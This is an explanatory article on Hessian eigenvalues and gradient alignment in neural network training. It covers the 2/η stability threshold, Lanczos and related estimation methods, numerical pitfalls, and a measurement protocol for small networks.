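# Hessian Eigenvalues and Gradient Alignment as Diagnostics of Training in Small Neural Networks

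## The loss surface, its curvature and the stability of gradient descent

Researchers measure Hessian eigenvalues and gradient alignment while a neural network trains. The eigenvalues describe how strongly the loss curves as the network's parameters change. The alignment describes how much of the gradient lies along the most strongly curved directions. Researchers use both to judge whether training is stable and, more contentiously, to identify the directions in which the network learns.

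A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters. A network that classifies handwritten digits, for example, takes the pixels of an image and returns ten scores, one for each digit. If all the parameters are put in one long list, θ, each possible version of the network is a point in a space with one dimension per parameter. The training loss L(θ) is a single number that measures how badly that version does on the training examples. It is usually the average over the training set of a penalty per example, such as the squared difference between the output and the right answer. If the loss is treated as a height above each point, these heights form the loss surface, and training is a search for low points on it.

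The gradient g is the list of slopes of the loss, one per parameter. It points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so gradient descent steps the other way, over and over:

θ → θ − ηg

The learning rate η, often called the step size, sets how far each step goes for a given gradient. Full-batch gradient descent computes the gradient g from the whole training set. Grosse points out in the course notes *Taylor Approximations* that this usually takes too much computation, so practitioners use stochastic gradient descent (SGD) instead. SGD estimates the gradient from a mini-batch, a small random sample that changes at every step. The estimate is correct on average, but its error varies from step to step. The basic theory starts with full-batch descent, which is much easier to analyse because it has no such noise.

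### Curvature and the Hessian

The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, and it describes how the slope of the loss changes as the parameters change. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the slope along parameter i changes as parameter j changes. A network with N parameters has an N × N Hessian.

Slope and curvature together give the second-order Taylor expansion, which approximates the loss after a small move d:

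L(θ + d) ≈ L(θ) + gᵀd + ½ dᵀHd

The term gᵀd is what the change in loss would be if the surface were a plane. The last term corrects for curvature. The remaining error shrinks faster than the square of the length of d, so the formula is very accurate when d is small but may be useless when d is large.

The Hessian is symmetric because the order of differentiation does not affect the result, so it has a full set of orthogonal eigenvectors. An eigenvector v is a direction that the matrix only scales, so Hv = λv, where the scaling factor λ is its eigenvalue. For the Hessian, λ is the curvature of the loss along v. *Characterizing Optimizer-Dependent Training Dynamics Through Hessian Eigenvector Displacement and Localization* (Marjankowska, Modugno and Barucca, 2026) distinguishes the eigenvalues, which give the size of the curvature, from the eigenvectors, which identify the parameters that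 generate it. The curvature along any direction u is uᵀHu/‖u‖², a weighted average of the eigenvalues. The largest eigenvalue, λ₁, is therefore the maximum curvature in any direction, and is called the sharpness.

The loss surface bends upwards along a direction with a positive eigenvalue, as it does across a valley, and downwards along one with a negative eigenvalue, as it does across a ridge. Along a direction with a zero eigenvalue, the surface has no curvature to second order, and its shape depends on higher derivatives. Zero eigenvalues are common in networks, which often have more parameters than the data can determine. A point where the gradient is zero is a local minimum if all the eigenvalues are positive. If some are positive and some negative, it is a saddle point, where the loss can still decrease in some directions.

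### Where the threshold 2/η comes from

Suppose the loss really were quadratic, with its minimum at the origin and a loss of zero there. Choose the eigenvectors of H as the axes, and let x_i be the distance from the minimum along eigenvector i. The loss then splits into separate pieces, one per direction, with no cross terms:

L = ½ (λ₁x₁² + λ₂x₂² + … )

Differentiate, and the gradient's component along eigenvector i is

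g_i = λ_i x_i

Put that into the rule for gradient descent, and each coordinate follows its own rule, whatever the others do:

x_i → x_i − ηλ_i x_i = (1 − ηλ_i) x_i

After t steps the coordinate is (1 − ηλ_i)ᵗ times its starting value. Goh (2017), in *Why Momentum Really Works*, describes the result as a set of separate errors, each on its own solitary path to the minimum. Is the change of axes legitimate? Grosse, in *A Toy Model*, gives a homely reason to think so: draw the contours of a surface on paper, mark the downhill steps, and turn the sheet round on the desk. The steps still run downhill in the same way. (This fails for optimisers such as Adam, which rescale each parameter separately and so depend on the axes.)

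Everything now hangs on the multiplier 1 − ηλ_i. If ηλ_i lies between 0 and 1, the coordinate shrinks steadily towards zero. Between 1 and 2 the multiplier is negative but smaller than 1 in size, so each step overshoots the minimum and lands on the other side, a little closer than before. At exactly 2 the coordinate jumps back and forth between the same two points for ever. Above 2, every overshoot is bigger than the last. So a direction with positive curvature converges only if

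λ_i < 2/η

The stability threshold is 2/η, which is 200 for a learning rate of 0.01. Every direction has to satisfy the stability condition, so stability depends only on the sharpness, λ₁. If λ₁ exceeds 2/η, gradient descent diverges, even if the surface curves gently in every other direction.

If λ_i is zero, x_i never moves. If λ_i is negative, the multiplier is larger than 1 at any learning rate, so x_i moves away from the origin, which is downhill. This would continue forever on a true quadratic, but on a real loss surface the parameters soon leave the region where the quadratic approximation holds.

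Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, state that at a point where the sharpness exceeds the threshold 2/η, gradient descent would diverge if it ran on the quadratic approximation around that point. It may not diverge on the real surface, because the curvature there changes as the parameters move. Beneventano (2026), in *Edge of (Stochastic) Stability made simple*, remarks that classical optimisation treats learning rates at or beyond the threshold as mistakes, yet neural networks often train successfully right at it.

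### A steep and a shallow direction

Cohen and colleagues illustrate the threshold with a surface whose two eigenvalues are 20 and 1, and the arithmetic is easy to follow by hand. Call the steep coordinate x and the shallow one y:

L = ½ (20x² + y²)

Gradient descent is stable along the steep direction when η is below 2/20 = 0.1. In this example, it starts at x = 1, y = 1, where the loss is 10.5 and the gradient is (20, 1). With η = 0.09, the first step subtracts 1.8 from x and 0.09 from y, giving (−0.8, 0.91). With η = 0.11, it subtracts 2.2 and 0.11, giving (−1.2, 0.89). Each step multiplies x by −0.8 in the first run and by −1.2 in the second.

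| Step | x (η = 0.09) | y (η = 0.09) | Loss (η = 0.09) | x (η = 0.11) | y (η = 0.11) | Loss (η = 0.11) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 10.5 | 1 | 1 | 10.5 |
| 1 | −0.8 | 0.91 | 6.81 | −1.2 | 0.89 | 14.8 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.828 | 4.44 | 1.44 | 0.792 | 21.0 |
| 3 | −0.512 | 0.754 | 2.91 | −1.73 | 0.705 | 30.1 |
| 10 | 0.107 | 0.389 | 0.191 | 6.19 | 0.312 | 383 |
| 20 | 0.0115 | 0.152 | 0.0128 | 38.3 | 0.097 | 14,698 |

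Only x diverges at the higher learning rate. The shallow coordinate, y, gets closer to its minimum than it does at the lower rate. After twenty steps, y is 0.097 in the diverging run and 0.152 in the converging one.

The failure may also not show in the loss curve at first. Suppose the second run starts at x = 0.001 instead of 1, almost on the valley floor. The loss is then about 0.5, nearly all of it from y, and it falls to 0.014 over seventeen steps, as it would in a stable run. Meanwhile x grows by a fifth per step but is still too small to affect the loss noticeably. By step 30 the loss is back up to 0.56. The loss shows no problem until step 18, although the sharpness is above the threshold from the start.

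The steep direction also slows progress along the shallow one, because it caps the learning rate for both. With a learning rate just under the cap of 0.1, y halves in about seven steps. If the steep eigenvalue were 1,000, the cap would be 0.002 and halving y would take about 350 steps, even though nothing about the shallow direction had changed. Grosse's *A Toy Model* gives the general rule that the number of steps needed to reach a given small loss grows in proportion to the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest non-zero one. Late in such a run, nearly all the remaining loss lies in the shallow directions.

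### Why steep directions fill the gradient

The gradient can point mainly along directions that hold little of the remaining loss, because it depends more strongly on curvature than the loss does. Direction i contributes ½λ_i x_i² to the loss, and the squared gradient in that direction is λ_i²x_i², which is 2λ_i times as large. If two directions hold equal amounts of loss and one is twenty times as curved as the other, the more curved direction has twenty times the squared gradient.

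The converging run above shows the effect. At step 20, the steep direction accounts for 10% of the remaining loss and 70% of the gradient's squared length. Ten steps later, it accounts for less than 1% of the loss but still 15% of the squared length.

Researchers measure this with the alignment fraction f, the share of the gradient's squared length that lies in the top subspace. The top subspace is the span of the k eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, where k is usually the number of classes the network has to tell apart, and all the directions at right angles to it make up the bulk subspace. On a quadratic, as Deng, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Suspicious Alignment of SGD*, write it out,

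f = (sum of λ_i²x_i² over the top k directions) / (sum of λ_i²x_i² over all directions)

The squares make f very sensitive to small displacements when the eigenvalues are far apart. *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?* (Song, Ahn and Yun, 2024) uses the example of a surface with eigenvalues 1,000 and 1 and the point x = 0.01, y = 0.5, slightly off the valley floor. The gradient there is (10, 0.5). The paper reports its alignment with the steep direction as about 0.999, using χ, the square root of f; f itself is about 0.998. Yet the steep direction accounts for only 29% of the loss. At x = 0.002, with y unchanged, f is still 0.94, but the steep direction accounts for only 1.6% of the loss.

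A large gradient component might still be a sign of progress, if a step along it lowers the loss a great deal. To first order it does. Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018), in *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, use the first-order formula, in which a step of gradient descent changes the loss by −η‖g‖², so each direction contributes according to its squared gradient. Keep the second-order term as well, and the contribution of direction i becomes

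−η g_i² (1 − ½ηλ_i)

For a shallow direction, the bracket is close to 1 and the first-order estimate is accurate. For a direction near the stability threshold, the bracket is close to zero, and the step moves the parameters to the other side of the valley, where the loss is nearly the same. Beyond the threshold, the bracket is negative and the step raises the loss. In the run with η = 0.09, the first-order formula predicts that the first step will lower the loss by 36, more than three times the initial loss, but the actual drop is 3.7.

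### Descending the loss, or following the curvature

In gradient descent on a fixed quadratic loss, every step follows the gradient, and the curvature determines which directions converge, how fast, and whether the run diverges. A neural network's curvature varies across its loss surface, so training may be drawn towards some regions and kept out of others for reasons that have little to do with how low the loss is there. This makes it harder to separate the effect of descending the loss from the effect of curvature.

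Researchers still disagree about whether learning happens mostly inside the top subspace. Gur-Ari and colleagues found that gradients concentrate in this subspace during training, and suggested that most learning may happen there too. *Mini-batch Noise Lowers Sharpness via Dominant-Subspace Fluctuations* (2026) starts from the same alignment but argues that the top subspace matters for explaining how sharpness changes, and is not where the loss mainly falls.

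Small networks are useful for studying curvature because a researcher can compute the whole Hessian and check every claim about it directly. In a February 2026 blog post, *Fun facts about loss hessian eigenvalues*, Liu uses a toy network with 1,600 parameters. Its Hessian has 2.56 million entries, and an ordinary laptop can find all 1,600 eigenvalues in seconds. In a companion post, *Flat directions (in weight space) are high frequency modes (in function space)*, Liu takes networks of width 20 that fit a curve, nudges the parameters along one eigenvector at a time, and plots how the fitted curve changes.

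The advantage disappears quickly as networks grow. Marjankowska and colleagues train a modest digit classifier with two hidden layers of 100 units and roughly 90,000 parameters. Its Hessian would have about eight billion entries and fill some 32 gigabytes in single precision. Instead of forming it, they estimate only the leading eigenvectors with an iterative method. Such estimates can be wrong, but small networks make it possible to check them. *The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks* (2026) computes the full Hessian of its smallest networks by finite differences (nudging the parameters and recording the change) to verify the iterative method it uses on all of them.

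## How the eigenvalues, the eigenvectors and the gradient's alignment are measured

The most direct way to find a Hessian's eigenvalues is to compute every entry of the matrix and run a standard eigenvalue routine on it. Liu's toy network has 1,600 parameters, so its Hessian takes up about 10 MB in 32-bit numbers. Memory grows with the square of the number of parameters, and computing time with the cube. The digit classifier that Marjankowska and colleagues train has 89,610 parameters, 56 times as many, so its Hessian would take up 32 GB, and finding all the eigenvalues would take roughly 175,000 times as long.

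Networks of intermediate size make good test cases for faster methods. Fernandez, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Connecting Parameter Magnitudes and Hessian Eigenspaces at Scale using Sketched Methods*, compute the exact eigenvectors for a network with 7,030 parameters, whose Hessian takes about 200 MB. Ghorbani, Krishnan and Xiao (2019), in *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density*, compute the exact eigenvalues for a network with 15,910 parameters, whose Hessian takes about 1 GB. Both groups check a faster method against the exact results, then use it on networks too large for exact computation. The faster methods only need to multiply the Hessian by a vector, so they never form the matrix.

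### Multiplying by the Hessian without forming it

The Hessian-vector product Hv describes how the gradient changes as the parameters move in the direction v. Barak Pearlmutter published an exact way to compute it in 1994, and it needs two rounds of ordinary differentiation:

```
hvp(v):
    g = gradient of the loss, kept as a function of the parameters
    s = g · v, with v held constant
    return the gradient of s
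```

This works because s is the sum of the terms g_i v_i. Differentiating s with respect to parameter j gives the sum of H_ij v_i, which is entry j of Hv.

For example, suppose a network with two parameters, a and b, outputs ab, and the right answer is 1, so L = ½(ab − 1)². At a = 2, b = 1, the gradient is ((ab − 1)b, (ab − 1)a) = (1, 2). Take v = (1, 0). Then s = (ab − 1)b, and its derivatives with respect to a and b are b² = 1 and 2ab − 1 = 3. So Hv = (1, 3), the first column of the Hessian. Taking v = (0, 1) gives the second column, (3, 4). A program can compute the whole Hessian this way, with one Hessian-vector product per parameter.

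In a benchmark published by ICLR Blogposts, an outlet linked to a machine-learning conference, computing one Hessian-vector product took two to four times as long as computing a gradient and used two to three times as much memory. The benchmark compared three ways of ordering the two differentiations in the software libraries JAX and PyTorch. In JAX, differentiating the gradient backwards a second time, as in the recipe above, was slightly slower than the two alternatives. For the full training set, the program averages the products from successive mini-batches, so the data need not all fit in memory.

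A cruder method approximates the Hessian-vector product by subtracting the gradient at θ − εv from the gradient at θ + εv and dividing by 2ε. The result is inaccurate if ε is so large that the curvature changes between the two points, or so small that the difference between the gradients is mostly rounding error. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (Granziol and Juarev, 2026) works out the ε that best balances these errors. With 32-bit numbers and v of length 1, it is between about 0.001 and 0.01, which leaves an error of the order of 0.00001. With bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in large models, the best ε is about 0.1 and the error is about 0.01. On a small network, the exact product takes so little compute that the approximation is mainly useful for testing the code.

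### Power iteration and Lanczos

Power iteration repeatedly multiplies a random vector by the Hessian. Each multiplication scales the vector's component along eigenvector i by λ_i, so the component with the largest eigenvalue soon outgrows the others.

```
v = random vector of length 1
repeat:
    w = hvp(v)
    λ = v · w
    stop if the length of w − λv is small
    v = w / length of w
```

The two-parameter Hessian has eigenvalues 5.854 and −0.854. Starting from (1, 0), the successive estimates of the larger one are 1, 5.5, 5.846 and 5.854. They converge quickly because one eigenvalue is nearly seven times the size of the other. When the second eigenvalue is 99% of the first, shrinking the unwanted component a thousandfold takes almost 700 multiplications. To find the top k eigenvectors, the same method runs on k vectors at once and keeps them at right angles to one another. Its speed then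 depends on the ratio of eigenvalue k + 1 to eigenvalue k, so it is slow when the eigenvalues decline smoothly, as Fernandez and colleagues note.

Unlike power iteration, which keeps only the last vector, the Lanczos method keeps all of them and computes the best estimates of the eigenvalues and eigenvectors in the space they span.

```
q₁ = random vector of length 1
for i = 1 to m:
    w = hvp(qᵢ)
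    αᵢ = qᵢ · w
    subtract from w its components along q₁, …, qᵢ
    βᵢ = length of w
    qᵢ₊₁ = w / βᵢ
T = m × m matrix with the α's on its diagonal and β₁, …, βₘ₋₁ on either side
```

T is a small matrix that represents the Hessian restricted to the directions explored so far. Its largest eigenvalue is the greatest curvature among those directions, so it cannot exceed λ₁, apart from rounding error, and it rises towards λ₁ as m grows. If y is an eigenvector of T, the corresponding estimate of the Hessian's eigenvector is y₁q₁ + … + y_m q_m. Fifty steps on the 89,610-parameter classifier require fifty Hessian-vector products and about 18 MB to store the vectors.

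Gur-Ari and colleagues used this method to measure the top subspace, and Marjankowska and colleagues run it through `eigsh`, a routine in the Python library SciPy. *PyHessian* (2019) describes a dedicated package that estimates the leading eigenvalues, the trace and the full spectrum. In *Position* (2025), Dangel, Eschenhagen and colleagues present curvlinops, a library that represents the Hessian and related curvature matrices only as functions that multiply vectors, but lets users work with them like ordinary matrices.

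*BSFA* (2025) approximates the top eigenvectors without Hessian-vector products. It takes the most recent gradients (30 in its test on a small transformer) and finds the directions in which they vary most. This works because gradients tend to vary most along directions of high curvature. The method suits an optimiser that needs a rough subspace quickly, but it is a poor way to measure alignment because a subspace built from gradients will contain much of the gradient whatever the curvature is.

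### The whole spectrum, and large numbers of eigenvectors

Lanczos finds the extreme eigenvalues well but gives little direct information about the thousands in between. Stochastic Lanczos quadrature estimates the distribution of all the eigenvalues. It relies on a random vector having, on average, an equal share of its squared length along each eigenvector. Running Lanczos for m steps from such a vector produces m eigenvalues, each with a weight, which together approximate the full distribution.

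```
for each of R random starting vectors:
    run m Lanczos steps to get T
    for each eigenvalue ℓ of T, with eigenvector y of length 1:
        add a narrow bell curve centred at ℓ, with area y₁²
divide the total by R
```

Ghorbani and colleagues tested the method on their 15,910-parameter network, which has one hidden layer of 20 units and was trained on 1,000 handwritten digits. They used 90 steps, ten starting vectors and bell curves of variance 0.00001. This took 900 Hessian-vector products, whereas building the full matrix would take 15,910. The total area between the estimated and exact curves was about 0.0012, where the area under each curve is 1. An older approach based on fixed polynomials, given the same number of products, blurred away almost all the detail.

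That error is small, but an estimate could miss ten outlying eigenvalues and still have a small error, because ten eigenvalues out of 15,910 have a combined area of only 0.0006. Ghorbani's group therefore compared the curves separately above 0.4, where the outliers lie, and found that the method did detect them. The bell curves have a standard deviation of about 0.003, so the plot cannot separate an eigenvalue of 0.001 from zero.

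Lanczos has to compute its Hessian-vector products one after another, even when hundreds of eigenvectors are needed. Fernandez and colleagues use sketching, which multiplies the Hessian by a large batch of random vectors in parallel. Each product is weighted towards the eigenvectors with large eigenvalues, so the products together nearly span the leading eigenspace. The method turns them into perpendicular vectors, estimates the small matrix that describes the Hessian within their span, and finds that matrix's eigenvectors. On the 7,030-parameter network, the sketched result closely followed the exact one for 350 eigenvectors. The last few eigenvectors in a sketch are the least accurate, so it is sensible to compute more than are needed.

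For the 89,610-parameter classifier, the costs compare as follows. One vector takes about 0.36 MB.

| Method | Result | Hessian-vector products | Vectors in memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full matrix | All eigenvalues and eigenvectors | 89,610 | 89,610 |
| Power iteration | One eigenvalue and its eigenvector | Tens to hundreds | 2 |
| Lanczos, 50 steps | A few leading eigenvalues and eigenvectors | 50 | 50 |
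| Stochastic Lanczos quadrature, 90 steps, 10 starts | Smoothed distribution of all eigenvalues | 900 | 90 |
| Sketching | About 1,000 leading eigenvalues and eigenvectors | Over 1,000, in parallel | Over 1,000 |

### The alignment fraction and its square root

Once the top eigenvectors v₁, …, v_k are known, the alignment fraction takes only k dot products:

f = ‖P_k g‖² / ‖g‖² = ((v₁ᵀg)² + … + (v_kᵀg)²) / ‖g‖²

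P_k projects a vector onto the top subspace, keeping the part inside the subspace and discarding the rest. In the two-parameter example, the top eigenvector is about (0.526, 0.851) and the gradient is (1, 2), so f = 0.992 for k = 1.

χ and f are easy to confuse, but χ is the square root of f, so it is larger for the same partial alignment. A χ of 0.95 corresponds to an f of 0.90, and a χ of 0.5 to an f of only 0.25. The values of f for the top and bulk subspaces add up to 1, unlike the values of χ. A gradient with χ = 0.95 for the top subspace still has a bulk component 31% as long as the whole gradient.

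The same confusion arises with single eigenvectors. A gradient spread evenly over the top ten eigenvectors has a tenth of its squared length along each one, but its cosine with each is the square root of a tenth, about 0.32. Marjankowska and colleagues compare cosines with 1/k = 0.1 and find that the cosine for the leading eigenvector is well above it. They suggest that their mini-batch gradients explain the gap, but some of it may arise because 1/k is the benchmark for the squared cosine.

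The chance baseline for f is k/N, because a random direction in N dimensions has on average 1/N of its squared length along each axis. For the 89,610-parameter classifier with k = 10, this is about 0.0001, and the corresponding χ is about 0.01. Almost any measured alignment exceeds this baseline, so comparing against it is a weak test.

A stricter baseline allows for the fact that steep directions inflate the gradient. Suppose the loss is quadratic and the parameters are displaced from the minimum in a random direction. Then f is roughly

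(λ₁² + … + λ_k²) / (sum of λ_i² over all directions)

If the classifier had ten eigenvalues of 10 and 89,600 of 0.01, this ratio would be 0.99, even though the displacement favours no direction. The denominator equals the average squared length of Hz over random vectors z whose entries are +1 or −1, so a few dozen products usually estimate it well without the full spectrum.

Computing eigenvectors at every step is expensive, so Gur-Ari and colleagues also use a proxy that needs just one Hessian-vector product:

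gᵀHg / (‖g‖ ‖Hg‖)

The proxy is the cosine of the angle between the gradient and the Hessian times the gradient. Its expected value is calculated for a random vector in the top subspace with a component of +1 or −1 along each eigenvector. For this vector, the proxy equals Σλᵢ / √(k Σλᵢ²), where the sums run over the top k eigenvalues λᵢ. If the eigenvalues are proportional to 1, 2, …, k, the proxy is 0.89 for k = 10 and approaches √(3/4), about 0.87, as k grows.

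The proxy equals 1 whenever the gradient lies along a single eigenvector with a positive eigenvalue, even one in the bulk. On the surface with eigenvalues 20 and 1, for example, a gradient along the shallow direction gives a proxy of 1, although f is zero. A high value is therefore good evidence of alignment only if the bulk eigenvalues are close to zero. In that case the proxy equals χ times the value it would have for the top part of the gradient alone, so it behaves like χ rather than f.

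### Comparing top subspaces at two times

If the top subspace turned to a new position at every step, there would be little sense in talking about training inside it. Gur-Ari and colleagues measure its movement with the overlap. They take each top eigenvector at the later time, compute the share of its squared length that lies in the earlier top subspace, and average over all k. With the earlier and later eigenvectors as the columns of two matrices U and U′,

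overlap = ‖UᵀU′‖² / k

where the squared norm is the sum of the squares of all the entries. Identical subspaces score 1 and perpendicular ones 0. Fernandez and colleagues prove that the expected overlap of two random subspaces is exactly k/N. They compared several other measures and prefer this one because it averages over all the angles between the subspaces. Some of the alternatives collapse if one angle is large. Two ten-dimensional subspaces that share nine directions and differ completely in the tenth have an overlap of 0.9, while a measure that multiplies the cosines of the angles gives 0.

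Some papers take the square root of the overlap, too. *Rethinking Bregman Divergences in Kronecker-Factored Optimizers* (2026) does this for the top five eigenvectors of two curvature-related matrices, so a reported value of 0.9 would be 0.81 on the scale used here.

A high overlap between neighbouring checkpoints may also mean only that the network hardly moved. Liao and Kyrillidis (2026), in *Understanding the Subspace Stabilization of the Hessian and Gradient Covariance Matrix*, point out that a small enough learning rate pushes the overlap as close to 1 as one likes. They divide by the distance travelled:

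instability = √(1 − overlap) / ‖θ − θ′‖

An overlap of 0.99 after a move of length 0.1 gives an instability of 1. The same overlap after a move of length 10 gives an instability of 0.01, and the subspace is in fact stable. But a very long move makes the instability small however much the subspace changes, so both the overlap and the instability are reported.

The correction changed the findings. In a small multilayer perceptron and a two-layer convolutional network, each trained on ten classes, the overlap was nearly perfect for almost every k tested, but only k = 9, one less than the number of classes, also had consistently low instability. In a three-layer convolutional network, the overlap also stayed close to 1, but the instability showed that the subspace had not settled.

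### Choices that change the answer

Two correct measurements of the same run can give very different alignments, mainly because the gradient can be computed on a mini-batch or on the full training set. Gur-Ari and colleagues trained with mini-batches but computed both the gradient and the Hessian on the full training set. Marjankowska and colleagues compare a mini-batch gradient with the full-batch Hessian. A mini-batch gradient is the full gradient plus noise, and because the noise averages to zero, its squared length adds to that of the full gradient on average. Suppose the full gradient has a squared length of 1 in the top subspace and 9 in the bulk, so the top subspace's fraction is f = 0.1. If the noise adds 90 in the top subspace and 10 in the bulk, the mini-batch figure is about 91/110, or 0.83. Noise this concentrated in the top subspace is plausible, since Ghorbani and colleagues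 found that in a deep convolutional network without batch normalisation, the directions in which mini-batch gradients are largest mostly coincide with the top eigenvectors.

The largest eigenvalue of a mini-batch Hessian is, on average, at least as large as that of the full-batch Hessian, because the direction of maximum curvature can differ between batches. Sharpness measured on a small sample is therefore an upwardly biased estimate of full-batch sharpness. Some researchers measure mini-batch curvature on purpose, as a separate quantity.

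The choice of k matters because f can only rise as k increases. Researchers usually set k to the number of classes, although Gur-Ari and colleagues themselves saw the subspace start to become less stable once k exceeded the number of classes minus one. This choice isn't available for regression networks, which have no classes. Plotting f against k avoids having to choose a single value and shows whether the alignment depends on one eigenvector near the cut-off.

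*A Systematic Analysis of a Small Optimal Subspace for Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026), which studies networks trained to satisfy differential equations, ranks eigenvectors by how much of the gradient they contain instead of by curvature, and keeps the smallest set that holds a chosen share of the gradient. That share is high by construction, so the informative results are how many eigenvectors the set needs and whether they have high curvature.

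In plain SGD, the parameter update lies along the gradient, but in Adam it does not, because Adam averages past gradients and rescales each parameter. Marjankowska and colleagues measured both the gradient and the update, and found that Adam's updates lay much less along the top eigenvectors than SGD's. They also measured the net displacement over many steps, which can differ greatly from the individual steps. For example, parameters that jump across a valley and back make two large moves along the steep direction but have no net displacement.

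Measurements have to be frequent enough to catch short phases of training. Marjankowska's group computed eigenvectors about every 100 steps, and Fernandez's group did so every fifth step on their smallest network. In a convolutional network with 460,000 parameters, Ghorbani and colleagues saw large negative eigenvalues at the start of training that had disappeared after 400 steps. Measuring every 1,000 steps would have recorded the eigenvalues at the start but not how they changed over those 400 steps.

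### Numerical pitfalls

Those early negative eigenvalues can also make power iteration fail to find λ₁, because it finds the eigenvalue that is largest in absolute value. If the most negative eigenvalue is −8 and the most positive is 5, it returns −8. If the two are equal in size, it does not converge. In the two-parameter network at a = b = 0, the eigenvalues are 1 and −1, and power iteration started from (1, 0) alternates between the two axes and gives a curvature of zero at every step. If the first run returns a negative number μ, λ₁ can be found by running it again on the Hessian with |μ| added to every eigenvalue, then subtracting |μ| from the result.

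Lanczos finds both ends of the spectrum, so the user has to choose which eigenvalues to compute. SciPy's `eigsh` returns the eigenvalues largest in absolute value by default, and the algebraically largest with `which='LA'`. Published definitions of the top subspace differ in the same way. Fernandez and colleagues rank eigenvalues by absolute value, while *Accelerating LLM Pre-Training through Flat-Direction Dynamics Enhancement* (2026) uses the algebraically largest.

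Close eigenvalues make single eigenvectors unreliable. Suppose a matrix has eigenvalues 10, 9.99 and 1, and training adds 0.01 to the two off-diagonal entries that link the first two eigenvectors. Each of those eigenvectors turns by 32 degrees, but the plane they span does not move. A change of the same size linking one of them to the third eigenvector would tilt the plane by less than a tenth of a degree. In general, the Davis–Kahan theorem bounds the rotation of a subspace in terms of the size of the change divided by the gap to the remaining eigenvalues. The measurement of f is therefore reliable only when there is a clear gap after eigenvalue k.

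The solver's tolerance also has to be smaller than the gaps between the leading eigenvalues. Marjankowska and colleagues normally used a tolerance of 0.001, but switched to full machine precision when training with Adam on handwritten digits, where the gaps fell below that. They also had to allow for sign, because if v is an eigenvector, so is −v. A solver may return either, which would look like a complete reversal if the sign changed between two checkpoints.

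In Lanczos, rounding errors gradually make the q vectors less orthogonal. The method then repeats eigenvalues it has already found, as Granziol and Juarev describe, and these "ghosts" make a researcher counting outliers count too many. Subtracting the components along all the earlier vectors, as in the pseudocode above, prevents most of this, but many programs subtract only those along the last two to save time. Ghorbani and colleagues also add up their Hessian-vector products in double precision, even though the network runs in single precision.

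The matrix must also stay the same from one product to the next. Dropout, which switches off random units, changes the loss at every call. Random image cropping does too, as does reshuffling the data if the network uses batch normalisation. Ghorbani's group removed every such source of randomness. *Decentralized SGD with Controlled Disagreement Finds Flatter Minima* (2026) keeps the network in training mode but fixes the random seed, so the data order, batches and image changes are identical every time.

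ReLU, the most common activation function, can make automatic differentiation and finite differences give different curvatures. It outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive inputs unchanged, so its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. Automatic differentiation treats the second derivative as zero everywhere, while a finite difference taken across the jump includes it. For the function max(0, θ) near θ = 0, automatic differentiation gives a curvature of zero, and a finite difference with ε = 0.001 gives 500. In a network with many units and examples, each jump is much smaller, but the two methods may still disagree.

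Both answers have some validity. Granziol and Juarev show that on a smooth loss, a finite difference equals the curvature averaged over a short stretch, and a training step also covers a stretch rather than a single point. Many researchers avoid the issue by using a smooth activation function such as tanh. Marjankowska and colleagues kept ReLU because it is widely used, and they report stable results with it.

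### A protocol for a small network

The following procedure suits one person with an ordinary computer.

1. Build a digit classifier with 784 inputs, one hidden layer of 10 tanh units and ten outputs. It has 7,960 parameters, and its Hessian takes about 500 MB in double precision. Train it on a fixed set of 5,000 images, without dropout, batch normalisation or random changes to the images.
2. Write the Hessian-vector product for the full training set, in double precision. Check it against a finite difference for a few random directions. Then check that uᵀHv and vᵀHu agree for random u and v, since the Hessian is symmetric.
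3. Build the whole matrix at the start of training, after 100 steps and near the end. Compare its 20 largest eigenvalues, and the value of f, with those from Lanczos. If they disagree, run more Lanczos steps or tighten the tolerance before going on.
4. Measure every 10 steps for the first 500 steps, and every 100 after that. Record the loss, the 20 algebraically largest eigenvalues and their eigenvectors, and the most negative eigenvalue. Plot λ₁ on the same axes as the line 2/η.
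5. At each measurement, compute f for every k from 1 to 20. Do this for the full-batch gradient, for the mini-batch gradient and for the actual update, and plot the three separately.
6. Add both baselines to the plot: k/N, which is 0.0013 for k = 10, and the stricter one based on squared eigenvalues.
7. Save the parameters along with the eigenvectors. Compute the overlap between checkpoints and the instability for k = 9 and k = 10.
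8. At a few checkpoints, test λ₁ without any derivatives. Move the parameters by ε = 0.01 either way along v₁, add the two losses, subtract twice the loss in the middle, and divide by ε². The result should be close to λ₁. If it is not, try a smaller ε before suspecting the eigenvector, because the curvature may change over that distance.
9. Repeat the run with at least three random seeds. Publish the value of k, the data behind each gradient and Hessian, the solver's tolerance, and whether the alignment is squared.

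## What the spectrum of a small network looks like and what its top eigenvectors do

The Hessian of a trained classifier usually has a few large eigenvalues, about as many as there are classes, and many close to zero. Researchers call the large ones outliers and the rest the bulk. Some eigenvalues in the bulk are slightly negative. Levent Sagun, Léon Bottou and Yann LeCun described this pattern in small networks in 2016. Ghorbani and colleagues found it in much larger networks, and in papers from 2019 and 2020 Vardan Papyan traced the outliers to the classes in the data.

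### Two sources of curvature

The loss depends on the parameters only through the network's outputs. Curvature can therefore arise in the penalty, as a function of the outputs, or in the outputs, as functions of the parameters. Write f_k for output k on one training example and ℓ for the penalty on that example. The chain rule gives the slope along parameter i:

∂ℓ/∂θ_i = Σ_k (∂ℓ/∂f_k)(∂f_k/∂θ_i)

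Both factors change with the parameters, so differentiating again, this time with respect to parameter j, gives two sums. Averaged over the training examples, they make up the Hessian:

H_ij = average of Σ_k Σ_l (∂f_k/∂θ_i)(∂²ℓ/∂f_k∂f_l)(∂f_l/∂θ_j)
  + average of Σ_k (∂ℓ/∂f_k)(∂²f_k/∂θ_i∂θ_j)

The upper line is the Gauss–Newton part, which has no negative eigenvalues for the common losses because those losses are convex in the outputs. The lower line is the residual part. It multiplies the curvature of each output by the remaining error in that output, so it vanishes when the network fits every example exactly.

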